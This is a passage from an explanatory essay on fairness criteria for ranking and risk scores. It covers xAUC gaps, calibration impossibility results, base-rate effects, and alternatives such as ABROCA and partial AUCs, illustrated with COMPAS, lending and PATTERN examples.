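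Harmless comments about a frequently attacked group may really be closer to toxic, for example because they quote abuse to condemn it. An equality gap cannot separate that effect from the model's reaction to the identity term itself. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues addressed this by replacing terms for marginalized groups with terms for the corresponding majority and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, while sentences with terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than theirs. A website whose threshold falls between the scores of a sentence with "gay" and its counterpart will delete the first and keep the second.

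## Different base rates: when a gap appears in an accurate score

When positives are more common in one group than in another, the xAUC can show a large gap even if the score equals each person's exact chance of being positive. The central dispute about ranking criteria is whether this gap makes the score unfair. The dispute grew out of two theorems about calibration and error rates.

### The impossibility results

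Chouldechova derived an equation that links a group's error rates at a threshold to its base rate, p. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people above the threshold who turn out positive:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

In a group with base rate p, the share of people who are true positives is p times the true positive rate. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share who are false positives, and dividing the result by the share of negatives, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. So if two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives.

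For COMPAS, the first factor is 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 for black defendants and 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 for white defendants. This difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for black defendants. Their slightly higher PPV multiplies the ratio by 0.85, and their higher true positive rate multiplies it by 1.38. The product is about 1.9, which matches the ratio of the false positive rates ProPublica found, 44.9% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants.

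Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result without a threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for positives in both groups, and the same average score for negatives in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The proof is short. The average of a calibrated score is the group's base rate, a fact that *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) treats as the key to the result. If positives average x and negatives average y in both groups, then

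p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, or equivalently y = p·(1 − x + y)

This can hold for two different values of p only if y = 0 and x = 1, which is perfect prediction. Relaxing the three conditions does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet them only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Dropping one of the two conditions on average scores makes calibration possible. But according to *On Fairness and Calibration*, any method that satisfies both calibration and the remaining condition is no better than randomizing some of an existing classifier's predictions. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* calls that procedure "intuitively disturbing".

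These theorems rule out less than people sometimes suppose. They do exclude Hardt and colleagues' stricter version of equalized odds, which applies to whole score distributions, because equal distributions have equal averages. But a calibrated score can still have equal error rates at one threshold, as *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* points out. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B are positive, and that in both groups three quarters of the positives and one quarter of the negatives get the higher of two scores. The calibrated scores are then 0.82 and 0.33 for A, and 0.67 and 0.18 for B. With a threshold of 0.5, equalized odds holds exactly. Yet xAUC(A,B) is 15/16 and xAUC(B,A) is 9/16, the same figures as for the sixteen job applicants, whose scores were not calibrated.

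### An exact score with a large gap

A simpler example shows the effect of base rates alone. Suppose a lender knows that every applicant has either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying, and uses that chance as the score. A positive is someone who repays, and a high score helps the applicant. Each group has 100 people.

| Group | Score | People | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
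| A | 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 0.2 | 75 | 15 | 60 |

The base rates are 0.65 and 0.35. The score is calibrated in both groups, and no other score could rank people more accurately with the same information. The AUC within each group is 0.747, but between groups, xAUC(A,B) is 0.923 and xAUC(B,A) is 0.571.

The gap arises because some people with a score of 0.2 repay anyway. They make up 15 of the 35 repayers in group B, where most people have that score, but only 5 of the 65 in group A.

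Part of the gap depends on how the lender handles ties. The figures above assume that it orders people with the same score at random. If it placed B's members first in each tie, the xAUCs would be 0.852 and 0.816, and the overall AUC would stay at 0.80. This would nearly eliminate the gap without moving anyone ahead of a person more likely to repay, but the lender would be using group membership to break ties.

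That option exists only because there are two levels of risk. Suppose instead that the chance of repaying, r, varies smoothly from 0 to 1, and that the number of people at each level is proportional to r in group A and to 1 − r in group B. The number of defaulters in A and the number of repayers in B are then both proportional to r(1 − r) at each level, so the two sets of people have identical score distributions. Both within-group AUCs are 0.80 and xAUC(A,B) is 0.95, but xAUC(B,A) is exactly 0.5, which means that an exact score does no better than chance at telling B's repayers from A's defaulters.

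### Equal xAUCs with an uninformative score

A calibrated score can have equal xAUCs despite different base rates, as shown by a second pair of groups with 70 people in each.

| Group | Score | People | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| A | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| B | 0.4 | 70 | 28 | 42 |

The base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and every score equals the true share of repayers. A repayer from A outranks a defaulter from B if the repayer scores 0.9, as 36 of A's 42 repayers do. A repayer from B outranks a defaulter from A if the defaulter scores 0.2, as 24 of A's 28 defaulters do. Both fractions equal 6/7, so the xAUC gap is zero.

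The impossibility results therefore don't carry over to the xAUC. But equal xAUCs don't mean that both groups are treated well. The score gives no information about who in group B will repay, and a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse all 28 of B's repayers while accepting 36 of A's 42. This problem shows up in the within-group AUCs, which are 6/7 for A and 1/2 for B, but not in the xAUC gap.

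Calibration does not guarantee equal xAUCs either, as the earlier example with 24 borrowers showed. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves the same point for recommender systems, where a positive is an item that the user clicks and a high score helps the item's supplier. The proof uses a model that gives every item the average click rate of its group, so the model is calibrated within each group. But if the groups' averages differ, every item from the more popular group outranks every item from the other. The model therefore always ranks clicked items from the more popular group above unclicked items from the less popular group, but never ranks clicked items from the less popular group above unclicked items from the more popular one. If ties are broken at random, pairwise accuracy within each group is one half.

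The same model also shows that equal squared error does not guarantee equal xAUCs. If everyone in a group gets the group's base rate p as a score, the mean squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.2275 for both 0.65 and 0.35. The lending example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 has the same base rates, so comparing the two models shows how the gap changes with the lender's information. If the lender knows only each person's group, the xAUCs are 1 and 0. If it can also tell good prospects from poor ones, they are 0.923 and 0.571. If it could predict perfectly, both would be 1.

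A lender might deliberately withhold information from its model. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine a bank that wants to refuse black applicants, who live mostly in postal districts with high default rates. If black and white residents of the same district default at the same rate, a score based on the district alone is calibrated, and the bank can use it to turn away creditworthy black applicants. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who are among the strongest critics of measures such as the xAUC, also consider calibration a weak guarantee.

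### How large a gap to expect

Calling an xAUC gap unfair when base rates differ requires an assumption that Kallus and Zhou call "equipoise". This is the judgement that non-reoffenders picked at random from each race should face a similar risk of being misranked, even though one group has proportionally fewer of them.

The gap in the lending example looks larger when mistakes are measured by rate than by number. There are 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs of a repayer from A and a defaulter from B, and 35 × 35 = 1,225 pairs of a repayer from B and a defaulter from A. Counting ties as half, the score misranks 325 of the first kind and 525 of the second. The rate of mistakes is therefore 5.6 times as high for B's repayers, but the number is only 1.6 times as high. The rate suits a complaint on behalf of an individual repayer because it describes what that person faces, while the number suits someone who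 cares about total misranking in each direction.

An auditor can also ask how large the gap would be for an exact score with the same base rates and the same accuracy within groups. There is a simple formula if log-odds follow normal distributions with equal spread for positives and negatives in both groups. The log-odds of a chance p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Writing λ for the log-odds of a group's base rate, and z for the number at which Φ(z) equals the within-group AUC,

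xAUC(a,b) = Φ( z + (λₐ − λ_b) / 2z )

In Kallus and Zhou's analysis of the COMPAS data, positives are people who did not reoffend. They made up 49% of black defendants and 61% of white defendants, according to Chouldechova's figures from the same records. The within-group AUCs were 0.737 and 0.701, so 0.72 is a reasonable value for both, which makes z 0.583. The formula gives an xAUC of 0.57 for black non-reoffenders against white reoffenders, and 0.84 for white non-reoffenders against black reoffenders. Kallus and Zhou measured 0.604 and 0.813.

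Different base rates could therefore account for more than the whole gap of 0.21. This calculation is rough, because real scores do not follow normal curves exactly and the two AUCs were not quite equal. Still, it makes the gap much weaker evidence of a fault in the model. It also suggests that the gap would be much smaller if prediction were better. With a within-group AUC of 0.90 and the same base rates, the formula gives 0.86 and 0.93.

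A gap smaller than expected can be a sign that the score misstates one group's risk. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, because the score took no account of sex. Adding sex to the model would correct this by lowering women's scores relative to men's. It would usually also widen the xAUC gap between the sexes, since men reoffend more often. An auditor who wanted the smallest gap would then prefer the model that overstates women's risk.

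### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are an expected result of estimating risk correctly. In their view, a lender or judge is fair if they hold everyone to the same standard, treating two people with the same risk alike. Whether they do so depends on how they treat people near the threshold, but error rates also depend on people far above or below it, and therefore on how risk is distributed in each group. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

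Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the argument in a longer paper with the same title. Their main example is diabetes screening, where a high score helps patients who have the disease and inconveniences those who do not. In a sample of about 15,000 American adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%, they will test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they will test 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans.

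Doctors could test 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. They would then miss some Asian Americans with a relatively high risk and test some white Americans for whom the test is not worthwhile, leaving members of both groups worse off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, the best decision rule will neither select equal shares of the groups nor give them equal false positive rates.

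That theorem concerns decisions at a threshold, but the reasoning extends to rankings. A clinic with too few appointments does the most good by seeing the patients at highest risk first. If closing an xAUC gap requires moving a patient with a 3% risk ahead of one with a 5% risk, someone has to justify that to the second patient. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, a more accurate classifier comes closer to applying one threshold to everyone's true risk, which is another reason to focus on accuracy.

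Equalizing an error measure can also favor less informative scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for the Broward County defendants, with an AUC of 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. At a threshold of 25%, black defendants had a much higher false positive rate than white defendants. They then made the scores of black defendants less informative by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same score, their average risk. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57. The example in which everyone in group B scores 0.4 has the same flaw.

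Corbett-Davies and Goel reject AUC parity, among other criteria, though they concede that the AUC is a reasonable, if imperfect, measure of how well a score predicts, because it adjusts for base rates. The xAUC does not make this adjustment. In the first lending example, unequal base rates produce an xAUC gap of 0.35 even though the within-group AUCs are identical, so the objection applies more strongly to cross-group measures.

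The philosopher Brian Hedden made a related argument in 2021. In his example, each person has a coin with a known bias, and people whose coins land heads are the positives. The score is the coin's chance of landing heads. Nobody could predict better, and the score depends only on the coin. Yet it can violate nearly every statistical criterion of fairness, even when the groups have equal base rates. Hedden concluded that none of these criteria is necessary for fairness, with the possible exception of calibration. The lending example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 is such a case if one reads those numbers as the biases of coins.

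### The people who are misranked

The opposing argument starts with the people who lose out. Kleinberg and colleagues note that negatives who get higher scores than negatives in another group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". In the lending example, B's repayers pay the money back just as A's do, which is all that matters to the lender. Yet 43% of B's repayers have a score of 0.2, compared with 8% of A's.

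Chouldechova showed how such differences turn into penalties. Suppose a court gives one sentence to defendants rated high risk and a shorter one to everyone else. The average difference in sentence between black and white non-reoffenders is then the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If the longer sentence is two years longer, ProPublica's rates imply that, among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants spend about five more months in prison on average than white defendants, whether or not the score is calibrated.

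Defenders of the score can answer that it treats each person according to the evidence. Repayers from A and B with a score of 0.2 are in the same position, and the lender cannot distinguish either of them from the many defaulters with that score. Both descriptions of the example are correct, but they differ over whether a fair score should treat people alike when they have the same evidence or when they have the same outcome, and calculation cannot settle that question. Calibration and a common threshold reflect the first idea, while equalized odds and the xAUC reflect the second.

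The coin example favours the first idea partly because a coin's bias is a fact about the coin. A borrower's score of 0.2 is the repayment rate among people whose files look similar, and a lender that recorded different information might give the same borrower 0.8. Critics made a similar reply to Hedden in a paper summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They accept that some automated systems can be fair without meeting the criteria, but deny that Hedden's argument covers most systems now in use, and think some criteria may be necessary for some of those.

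If the lender could have collected better information about group B at reasonable cost, the group's repayers have a complaint that people holding coins do not. If the lender could not, the case for blaming the score is much weaker, though one may still object to using such a crude score for an important decision.

Whether fairness requires calibration is also disputed. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that in ordinary hiring, people do not consider a lack of calibration to be unfair bias, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard. Calibration also depends on which groups are checked. A score can be calibrated for women and for men overall, yet overstate the risk of young women and understate that of older women.

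### When labels or base rates reflect injustice

Biased arrest records can distort an xAUC gap as well as a within-group AUC. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. A model that predicts arrests can therefore overstate the risk that black defendants will commit crimes.

Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups will offend. Half of each group has some warning sign in their records, and 70% of those people offend, compared with 10% of the rest. The groups behave identically, but the police arrest 90% of offenders in group A and only 45% in group B. Here a positive is someone who offends, and a high score harms the person. A score calibrated to arrests looks like this:

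| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the warning sign | 0.63 | 0.315 |
| Score without it | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Share who offend | 40% | 40% |
| Share whom the police arrest | 36% | 18% |

Measured against actual behaviour, xAUC(A,B) is 0.97 and xAUC(B,A) is 0.66, so non-offenders from A outrank offenders from B in about a third of pairs. A score based on the warning sign alone would have an xAUC of 0.81 in both directions.

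An auditor who has only arrest records would find xAUCs of 0.95 and 0.62, so the gap would be plain to see. The calibration check would find nothing wrong. But the auditor could not tell this gap from the one in the lending example, since in both cases the score matches the recorded outcomes exactly. Comparing the gap with what the base rates predict does not help, because the recorded base rates are themselves wrong. To settle the matter, the auditor would need evidence from outside the dataset, such as surveys of offending or a study of police practice. (Missing outcomes cause further trouble, since a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

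One common response is to predict outcomes that are harder to distort. Many researchers believe that biased policing affects arrests for violent crimes less. In Broward County the police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the groups' reoffending rates probably do differ, though they acknowledge that rearrest only approximates reoffending.

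A correctly recorded difference can still be the result of injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past social and economic discrimination produced the differences in reoffending. They deny that this makes the estimates inaccurate, or that altering scores to equalize error rates would lead to better policy. Whether altering the scores would improve policy depends on how they are used. If high scores lead to detention, a group whose disadvantages raised its risk is punished further for those disadvantages. If high scores lead to job training or treatment, the group gets more help, and adjusting the scores to close the gap would take some of that help away.

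Even those who want to correct for history may prefer to do so openly. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that a bank could hold some groups to a different lending standard if doing so would lead to a better distribution of wealth over time. This would leave the risk estimates unchanged, so everyone could see how far the standards differ and argue about whether the difference is justified. However, the law may not allow different standards.

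### Rankings that fit the evidence

*Learning from Outcomes* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposes criteria that allow a ranking to favour a more successful group, as long as the data support it. The simplest criterion uses a relation called domination. One set of people dominates another of the same size if each of its members can be paired with a lower-ranked member of the other set. A ranking is *domination-compatible* if no set dominates another that is noticeably more successful on average. This must hold for every pair of sets in a large collection, which can include overlapping sets such as women, people under 25, and women under 25.

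A stronger criterion, *evidence-consistency*, requires one assignment of scores that agrees with the ranking and has the correct average on every set in the collection. This still leaves a loophole. Suppose everyone in a set S has an 80% chance of success and everyone else has a 50% chance. Someone could give everyone in S the correct score of 0.8 and assign everyone else 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. The average score would still be about right for every large set chosen beforehand, but about half of the less promising people would outrank everyone in S.

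To close the loophole, Dwork and colleagues add sets that the ranking defines, such as everyone who shares a rank, and the members of each group who share a rank. In the example, people with a score of 1 then form their own set, and their 50% success rate exposes the manipulation. A score satisfies this stricter version if it is *multi-calibrated*, meaning calibrated within every set in the collection instead of only within two or three broad groups.

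The bank that scores people by postal district alone will fail multi-calibration if income predicts repayment and the collection of groups includes people with high incomes, because its score will be too low for them. The model that gives every item its group's average click rate would also fail, provided that the data contain something that distinguishes popular items from unpopular ones.

Dwork and colleagues describe the xAUC as similar to domination but significantly weaker. It is weaker in that it compares only two broad groups, but their criteria do not guarantee equal xAUCs. The exact score of 0.8 or 0.2 satisfies all of their criteria and has a gap of 0.35. The version that places group B first among people with the same score also satisfies them, because a ranking may separate people whose chances are equal, and its gap is less than 0.04. Both are consistent with the evidence, so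 the lender still has to choose between them.

The criteria are also limited by what the data contain. Dwork and colleagues imagine two schools, a wealthy one that offers advanced courses and a poor one that does not. Capable students at the poor school cannot show that they could pass such a course, and no algorithm can recover information that nobody recorded. With no other information, a university might reasonably give every student at the poor school a score of 0.4. That score would pass every test of consistency with the evidence, but the best students at the poor school would still rank below most of those admitted from the wealthy one.

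## Equal areas, unequal curves

Almost every ranking criterion described so far compares areas under curves. These areas can be equal even when two groups have very different error rates at the threshold a bank or court uses. Vogel and colleagues developed this objection in detail, after working out what the AUC criteria have in common.

### Five elementary differences

All the AUC criteria require two AUCs to be equal, but not every rule of this form is fair. Suppose a rule required Group A's positives to outrank Group B's positives as often as they outrank Group A's own negatives. If a score ranked A's positives above A's negatives 80% of the time, it would also have to rank them above B's equally deserving positives 80% of the time.

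The first theorem in the paper excludes such rules. It admits only rules that hold automatically when positives have the same characteristics in both groups and so do negatives. For each AUC, the test starts with the share of negatives in the distribution that should rank lower and subtracts the share of negatives in the distribution that should rank higher. A rule is admissible only if this difference is the same for both AUCs. Equal within-group AUC passes because the difference is 1 for both. The rule that favors Group A fails because the difference is 0 for the AUC that compares positives with positives and 1 for the other.

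The theorem also shows that every admissible rule sets some weighted sum of five differences to zero. For the hiring tool with sixteen applicants, the differences are:

| | Difference | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Chance that a negative from B outscores a negative from A, minus ½ | −5/16 |
| C₂ | Chance that a positive from A outscores a positive from B, minus ½ | 5/16 |
| C₃ | AUC(A) − xAUC(B,A) | 4/16 |
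| C₄ | xAUC(B,A) − xAUC(A,B) | −6/16 |
| C₅ | xAUC(A,B) − AUC(B) | 2/16 |

The earlier criteria combine these differences as follows:

| Criterion | Sum that must be zero | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal within-group AUC | C₃ + C₄ + C₅ | 0 |
| Equal xAUC | C₄ | −6/16 |
| No positive equality gap | C₂ | 5/16 |
| Each group's positives do equally well against everyone's negatives | C₃ and C₅, weighted by each group's share of all negatives | 3/16 |
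| Everyone's positives do equally well against each group's negatives | C₄, plus C₃ and C₅ weighted by each group's share of all positives | −3/16 |

The hiring tool meets the first criterion only because three sizeable differences cancel out. Vogel and colleagues also used the framework to propose new criteria. One measures, for each group, how often the score misranks pairs that include a member of that group, and compares the results. This criterion closely resembles the group-level AUC that Wang, Hong and colleagues proposed in 2026.

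### What equal areas guarantee

If two ROC curves have the same area under them, the difference between their heights averages zero, so neither curve can be above the other everywhere. If the curves are also continuous, they must cross at least once between their endpoints. Equal areas do not determine where the curves cross or how close they are elsewhere.

The meaning of a crossing depends on the criterion. If a positive from either group is equally likely to outscore a negative drawn from the whole population, some threshold gives both groups the same true positive rate. If a positive drawn from the whole population is equally likely to outscore a negative from either group, some threshold gives both groups the same false positive rate. If the within-group AUCs are equal, the groups can match on both true and false positive rates, but each group may need a different threshold.

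Equal xAUCs guarantee even less. Suppose scores are normally distributed with the same spread for the positives and negatives of both groups. Group a's positives average 0.8 and its negatives 0.2, while group b's average 0.6 and 0.4. The difference in means is 0.4 for both kinds of cross-group pair, so the xAUCs are equal. Yet group a has a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than group b at every threshold.

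Vogel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank that lends to applicants who score above a threshold. The positives are the creditworthy applicants, those who would repay. Bad borrowers have the same distribution of scores in both groups. In the first group, most creditworthy applicants score above 0.80, but a few score very low. In the second, none scores below 0.5, and most are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1. The low scores in the first group offset the high ones, so a creditworthy applicant from either group has the same chance of outranking a bad borrower.

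At a threshold of 0.85, the bank refuses 30% of creditworthy applicants in the first group and 60% in the second. The two rates are equal only at 0.72, where both are 20%, but about 25% of bad borrowers would also get loans at that threshold. Vogel and colleagues suggest the bank may not be able to sustain this, although the cost depends on what share of applicants are bad borrowers. If a tenth were, they would receive only about 3% of the loans.

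Another AUC criterion would not help much here. Bad borrowers' scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the two within-group AUCs and the two xAUCs are all equal. Even setting all five elementary differences to zero would not be enough in general, as the earlier example of widely spread toxicity scores showed.

### Equality at chosen points

The strongest remedy is to require that, among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in both groups. All five differences are then zero, and every admissible AUC criterion holds. This is Hardt and colleagues' stricter version of equalized odds, which conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. Vogel and colleagues expect this requirement to ruin ranking accuracy in many cases, so they require equality only at a few chosen points.

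To check one point, choose a share α and find the threshold t that this share of group a's positives pass. The gap at that point is the share of group b's positives who pass the same threshold, minus α:

Δ₊(α) = TPR_b(t) − α, where TPR_a(t) = α

TPR is the true positive rate. The gap for negatives, Δ₋(α), uses false positive rates. In the bank example, 70% of the first group's creditworthy applicants and 40% of the second's pass the threshold of 0.85, so Δ₊(0.7) is −0.3.

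A few points can control a whole interval if the distributions of scores have no flat or steep parts. Suppose the density of scores in every cell always lies between b and B. The curve of one group's rate against the other's then has a slope of at most B/b, so the gap cannot change much between neighbouring points. If the gap is at most ε at each chosen point and neighbouring points are at most h apart, then everywhere between them

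|Δ(α)| ≤ ε + h · (B + b) / 2b

The factor of one half appears because the nearest chosen point is never more than h/2 away. With points at 1/8 and 1/4 and a densest part twice as dense as the sparsest, the bound is ε + 0.19, which still allows a large gap. This bound is looser than necessary. The slope of the gap is the slope of the curve minus one, which is at most B/b − 1, and using this limit reduces the 0.19 to 0.06.

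### Training with the two kinds of constraint

Vogel and colleagues trained small neural networks to maximize overall AUC minus a penalty for unfairness. One version penalized a gap between two AUCs. The other penalized the gaps at 1/8 and 1/4 for both positives and negatives, because many decisions affect only people with high scores.

In the COMPAS data, a positive is someone who reoffends, and a high score harms the person. The groups are African-American defendants and everyone else, and the AUC penalty compares everyone's positives with each group's negatives. In the other two datasets, the penalty applies to the xAUC gap. In the Adult data, positives are again high earners, and the groups are women and men. The third dataset records which bank customers signed up for a savings product, and its groups are people aged 25 to 60 and everyone else.

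| Data and penalty | Overall AUC | AUC gap | Negatives: gap at 1/8, 1/4 | Positives: gap at 1/8, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.26, 0.32 | 0.29, 0.29 |
| COMPAS, AUC | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.06, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| COMPAS, points | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Adult, none | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.31, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| Adult, AUC | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.14 |
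| Adult, points | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.06, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.02 |
| Bank, none | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.00, 0.04 |
| Bank, AUC | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.03, 0.11 | 0.27, 0.37 |
| Bank, points | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.06, 0.21 |

On COMPAS, the unconstrained model flagged nearly 40% of African-American defendants who did not reoffend, at a threshold that flagged an eighth of the other non-reoffenders. The AUC penalty removed most of this disparity, and the pointwise penalty removed nearly all of the rest, so the case for constraining points on the curve as well as the area is modest for this dataset.

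The results on the Adult dataset support it better. Without a penalty, men on low incomes often outranked women on high incomes. The AUC penalty almost closed the xAUC gap, but partly by making high-earning women score higher than high-earning men, and the gap among positives at 1/4 grew from 0.06 to 0.14. The pointwise penalty avoided this.

The AUC penalty failed most strikingly on the bank data, where it reduced the xAUC gap from 0.13 to 0.05 but increased the gap among positives at 1/4 from 0.04 to 0.37. The pointwise penalty targets that point but still left a gap of 0.21 there. It also left a larger xAUC gap than the AUC penalty did on both the Adult and the bank data, so an institution that cares about the entire ranking might reasonably prefer the AUC penalty.

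### The area between two curves

Instead of choosing points, an auditor can add up the distances between the curves. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed the *absolute between-ROC area*, or ABROCA, which is the area between two groups' own ROC curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_a(v) − ROC_b(v)| dv

Here v is the false positive rate. Taking the absolute value prevents one group's advantage in one part of the plot from cancelling the other's advantage elsewhere. Suppose each group has four positives (+) and four negatives (−), in this order from the highest score down:

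| Group | Order | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First | + + + − − − − + | 0.75 |
| Second | − + + + + − − − | 0.75 |

The first group's curve has a height of ¾ all the way across. The second group's curve has a height of 0 for the first quarter and 1 after that. The areas are equal, but the ABROCA is ¼ × ¾ + ¾ × ¼ = 0.375.

Gardner and colleagues designed ABROCA for predictions about students, which schools may use to offer several kinds of help, each with its own threshold. They tested five models that predict who will drop out of an online course, using data from 44 courses and about four million learners, and inferred each learner's gender from their name. The models' average ABROCA ranged from 0.018 to 0.035. (They give the usual range as 0.5 to 1, which must be a mistake.) A naive Bayes model had the lowest average ABROCA, but its average AUC of 0.558 was little better than random guessing.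 A classification tree had the highest average AUC, 0.715, and the second-lowest average ABROCA, 0.028.

ABROCA improves on comparing within-group AUCs but, like them, does not compare people from different groups. The hiring tool orders its eight Group A applicants in the same pattern as its eight Group B applicants, so its ABROCA is zero despite its large xAUC gap. Gardner and colleagues describe the points where two curves cross as thresholds that satisfy equalized odds, but this is true only if both groups reach the crossing point at the same score.

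ABROCA has become popular in education research, according to *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024). *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (September 2026), an audit of models that estimate what students know, still uses the measure. Because chance alone makes ABROCA positive, the audit compares each value with those from randomly shuffled groups.

### Partial areas

A *partial AUC* covers only part of the ROC curve, such as false positive rates below 10%. Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, recommend it when only some thresholds matter. They argue that even someone who uses a single threshold should care about performance at nearby thresholds, because the population may change after training. Gardner and colleagues likewise suggest restricting ABROCA to a range of thresholds.

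For the two orders above, the partial area for false positive rates up to 1/4 is 0.19 for the first group and 0 for the second, although the full areas are equal. However, the same range of false positive rates can correspond to different scores in each group, so an auditor whose client uses one threshold for everyone would need to choose a range of scores instead.

### Precision-recall areas

Another option is the area under the *precision-recall curve*. Precision is the share of people above the threshold who are positive, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. Researchers often recommend this area when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that rarity is not a good reason to prefer this measure, and that it can favor groups with high base rates.

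They show how the two areas differ by setting the threshold t at the score of a random positive and averaging:

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) · E[FPR(t) / Pr(score > t)]

FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. The second formula divides each false positive rate by the share of people above the threshold. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there count for more.

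Among the eight loan applicants, two defaulters each rank immediately above a different repayer. In group b, the defaulter scores 70 and the repayer 60, and in group a, the defaulter scores 50 and the repayer 40. Correcting either mistake raises the AUC by 1/16. But if the precision-recall area is measured as the average of the precision at each repayer, correcting group b's mistake adds 0.063 to it, while correcting group a's adds only 0.033. A developer who could fix only one would have a reason to choose group b, whose members score higher.

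McDermott and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. If the score is calibrated for one group and that group's base rate falls towards zero, the probability that the most valuable mistake to correct lies entirely within the other group approaches one.

The simulations used two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and each step made the change that most improved either AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve. Choosing by AUC improved both groups, while choosing by precision-recall area favored the group with the higher base rate. In a more realistic version, which shuffled nearby scores at random, choosing by precision-recall area lowered the other group's AUC. That version had only 100 people in each group, so the group with the lower base rate had about one positive. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where base rates were similar, but showed the expected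 pattern where they differed more.

The preference for the top of the list is sometimes appropriate. McDermott and colleagues accept it where false positives are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern. Precision also shows users the effect of the base rate, which the AUC leaves out. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting rare violence, gives an example in which the AUC stays at about 0.70 while precision falls from about 70% to about 10% as the base rate falls from 50% to 3%. But this dependence on base rates makes precision-recall areas hard to compare between groups, because two groups with identical ROC curves will have different areas if their base rates differ.

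### The dispute over AUC as a summary

Some critics object to the AUC even for a single group. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, noted the familiar problem of crossing curves but considered another problem more serious. Because the best threshold depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of error, averaging over thresholds amounts to averaging over relative harms. The weights in that average depend on the model's own scores, so the AUC applies a different standard to each model. *One Curve, Different Weights* makes a similar complaint about comparing groups.

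Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the AUC can consistently summarize performance across thresholds. Their interpretation does not assume that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Hand's objection is also weaker when people use a score only to rank, because the meaning of the chance of ordering a random pair correctly does not depend on thresholds or costs.

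But public agencies do set thresholds. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) argues that choosing a model by AUC first and setting thresholds afterwards disguises a policy decision as a technical one. In one of its examples, two models classify the same ten cases. The first has an AUC of 0.84 and classifies 60% correctly at the threshold, while the second has an AUC of 0.64 but classifies 80% correctly.

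Their main case is PATTERN, a tool that the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether federal prisoners will be rearrested or return to custody. A high score can limit a prisoner's ability to earn earlier release. In 2020 the department called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. Northpointe had defended COMPAS in the same way, and the defence fails for the same reason. The department later moved the thresholds between risk categories, partly to reduce racial disparities, which would have been unnecessary if equal AUCs were enough to make the tool neutral.

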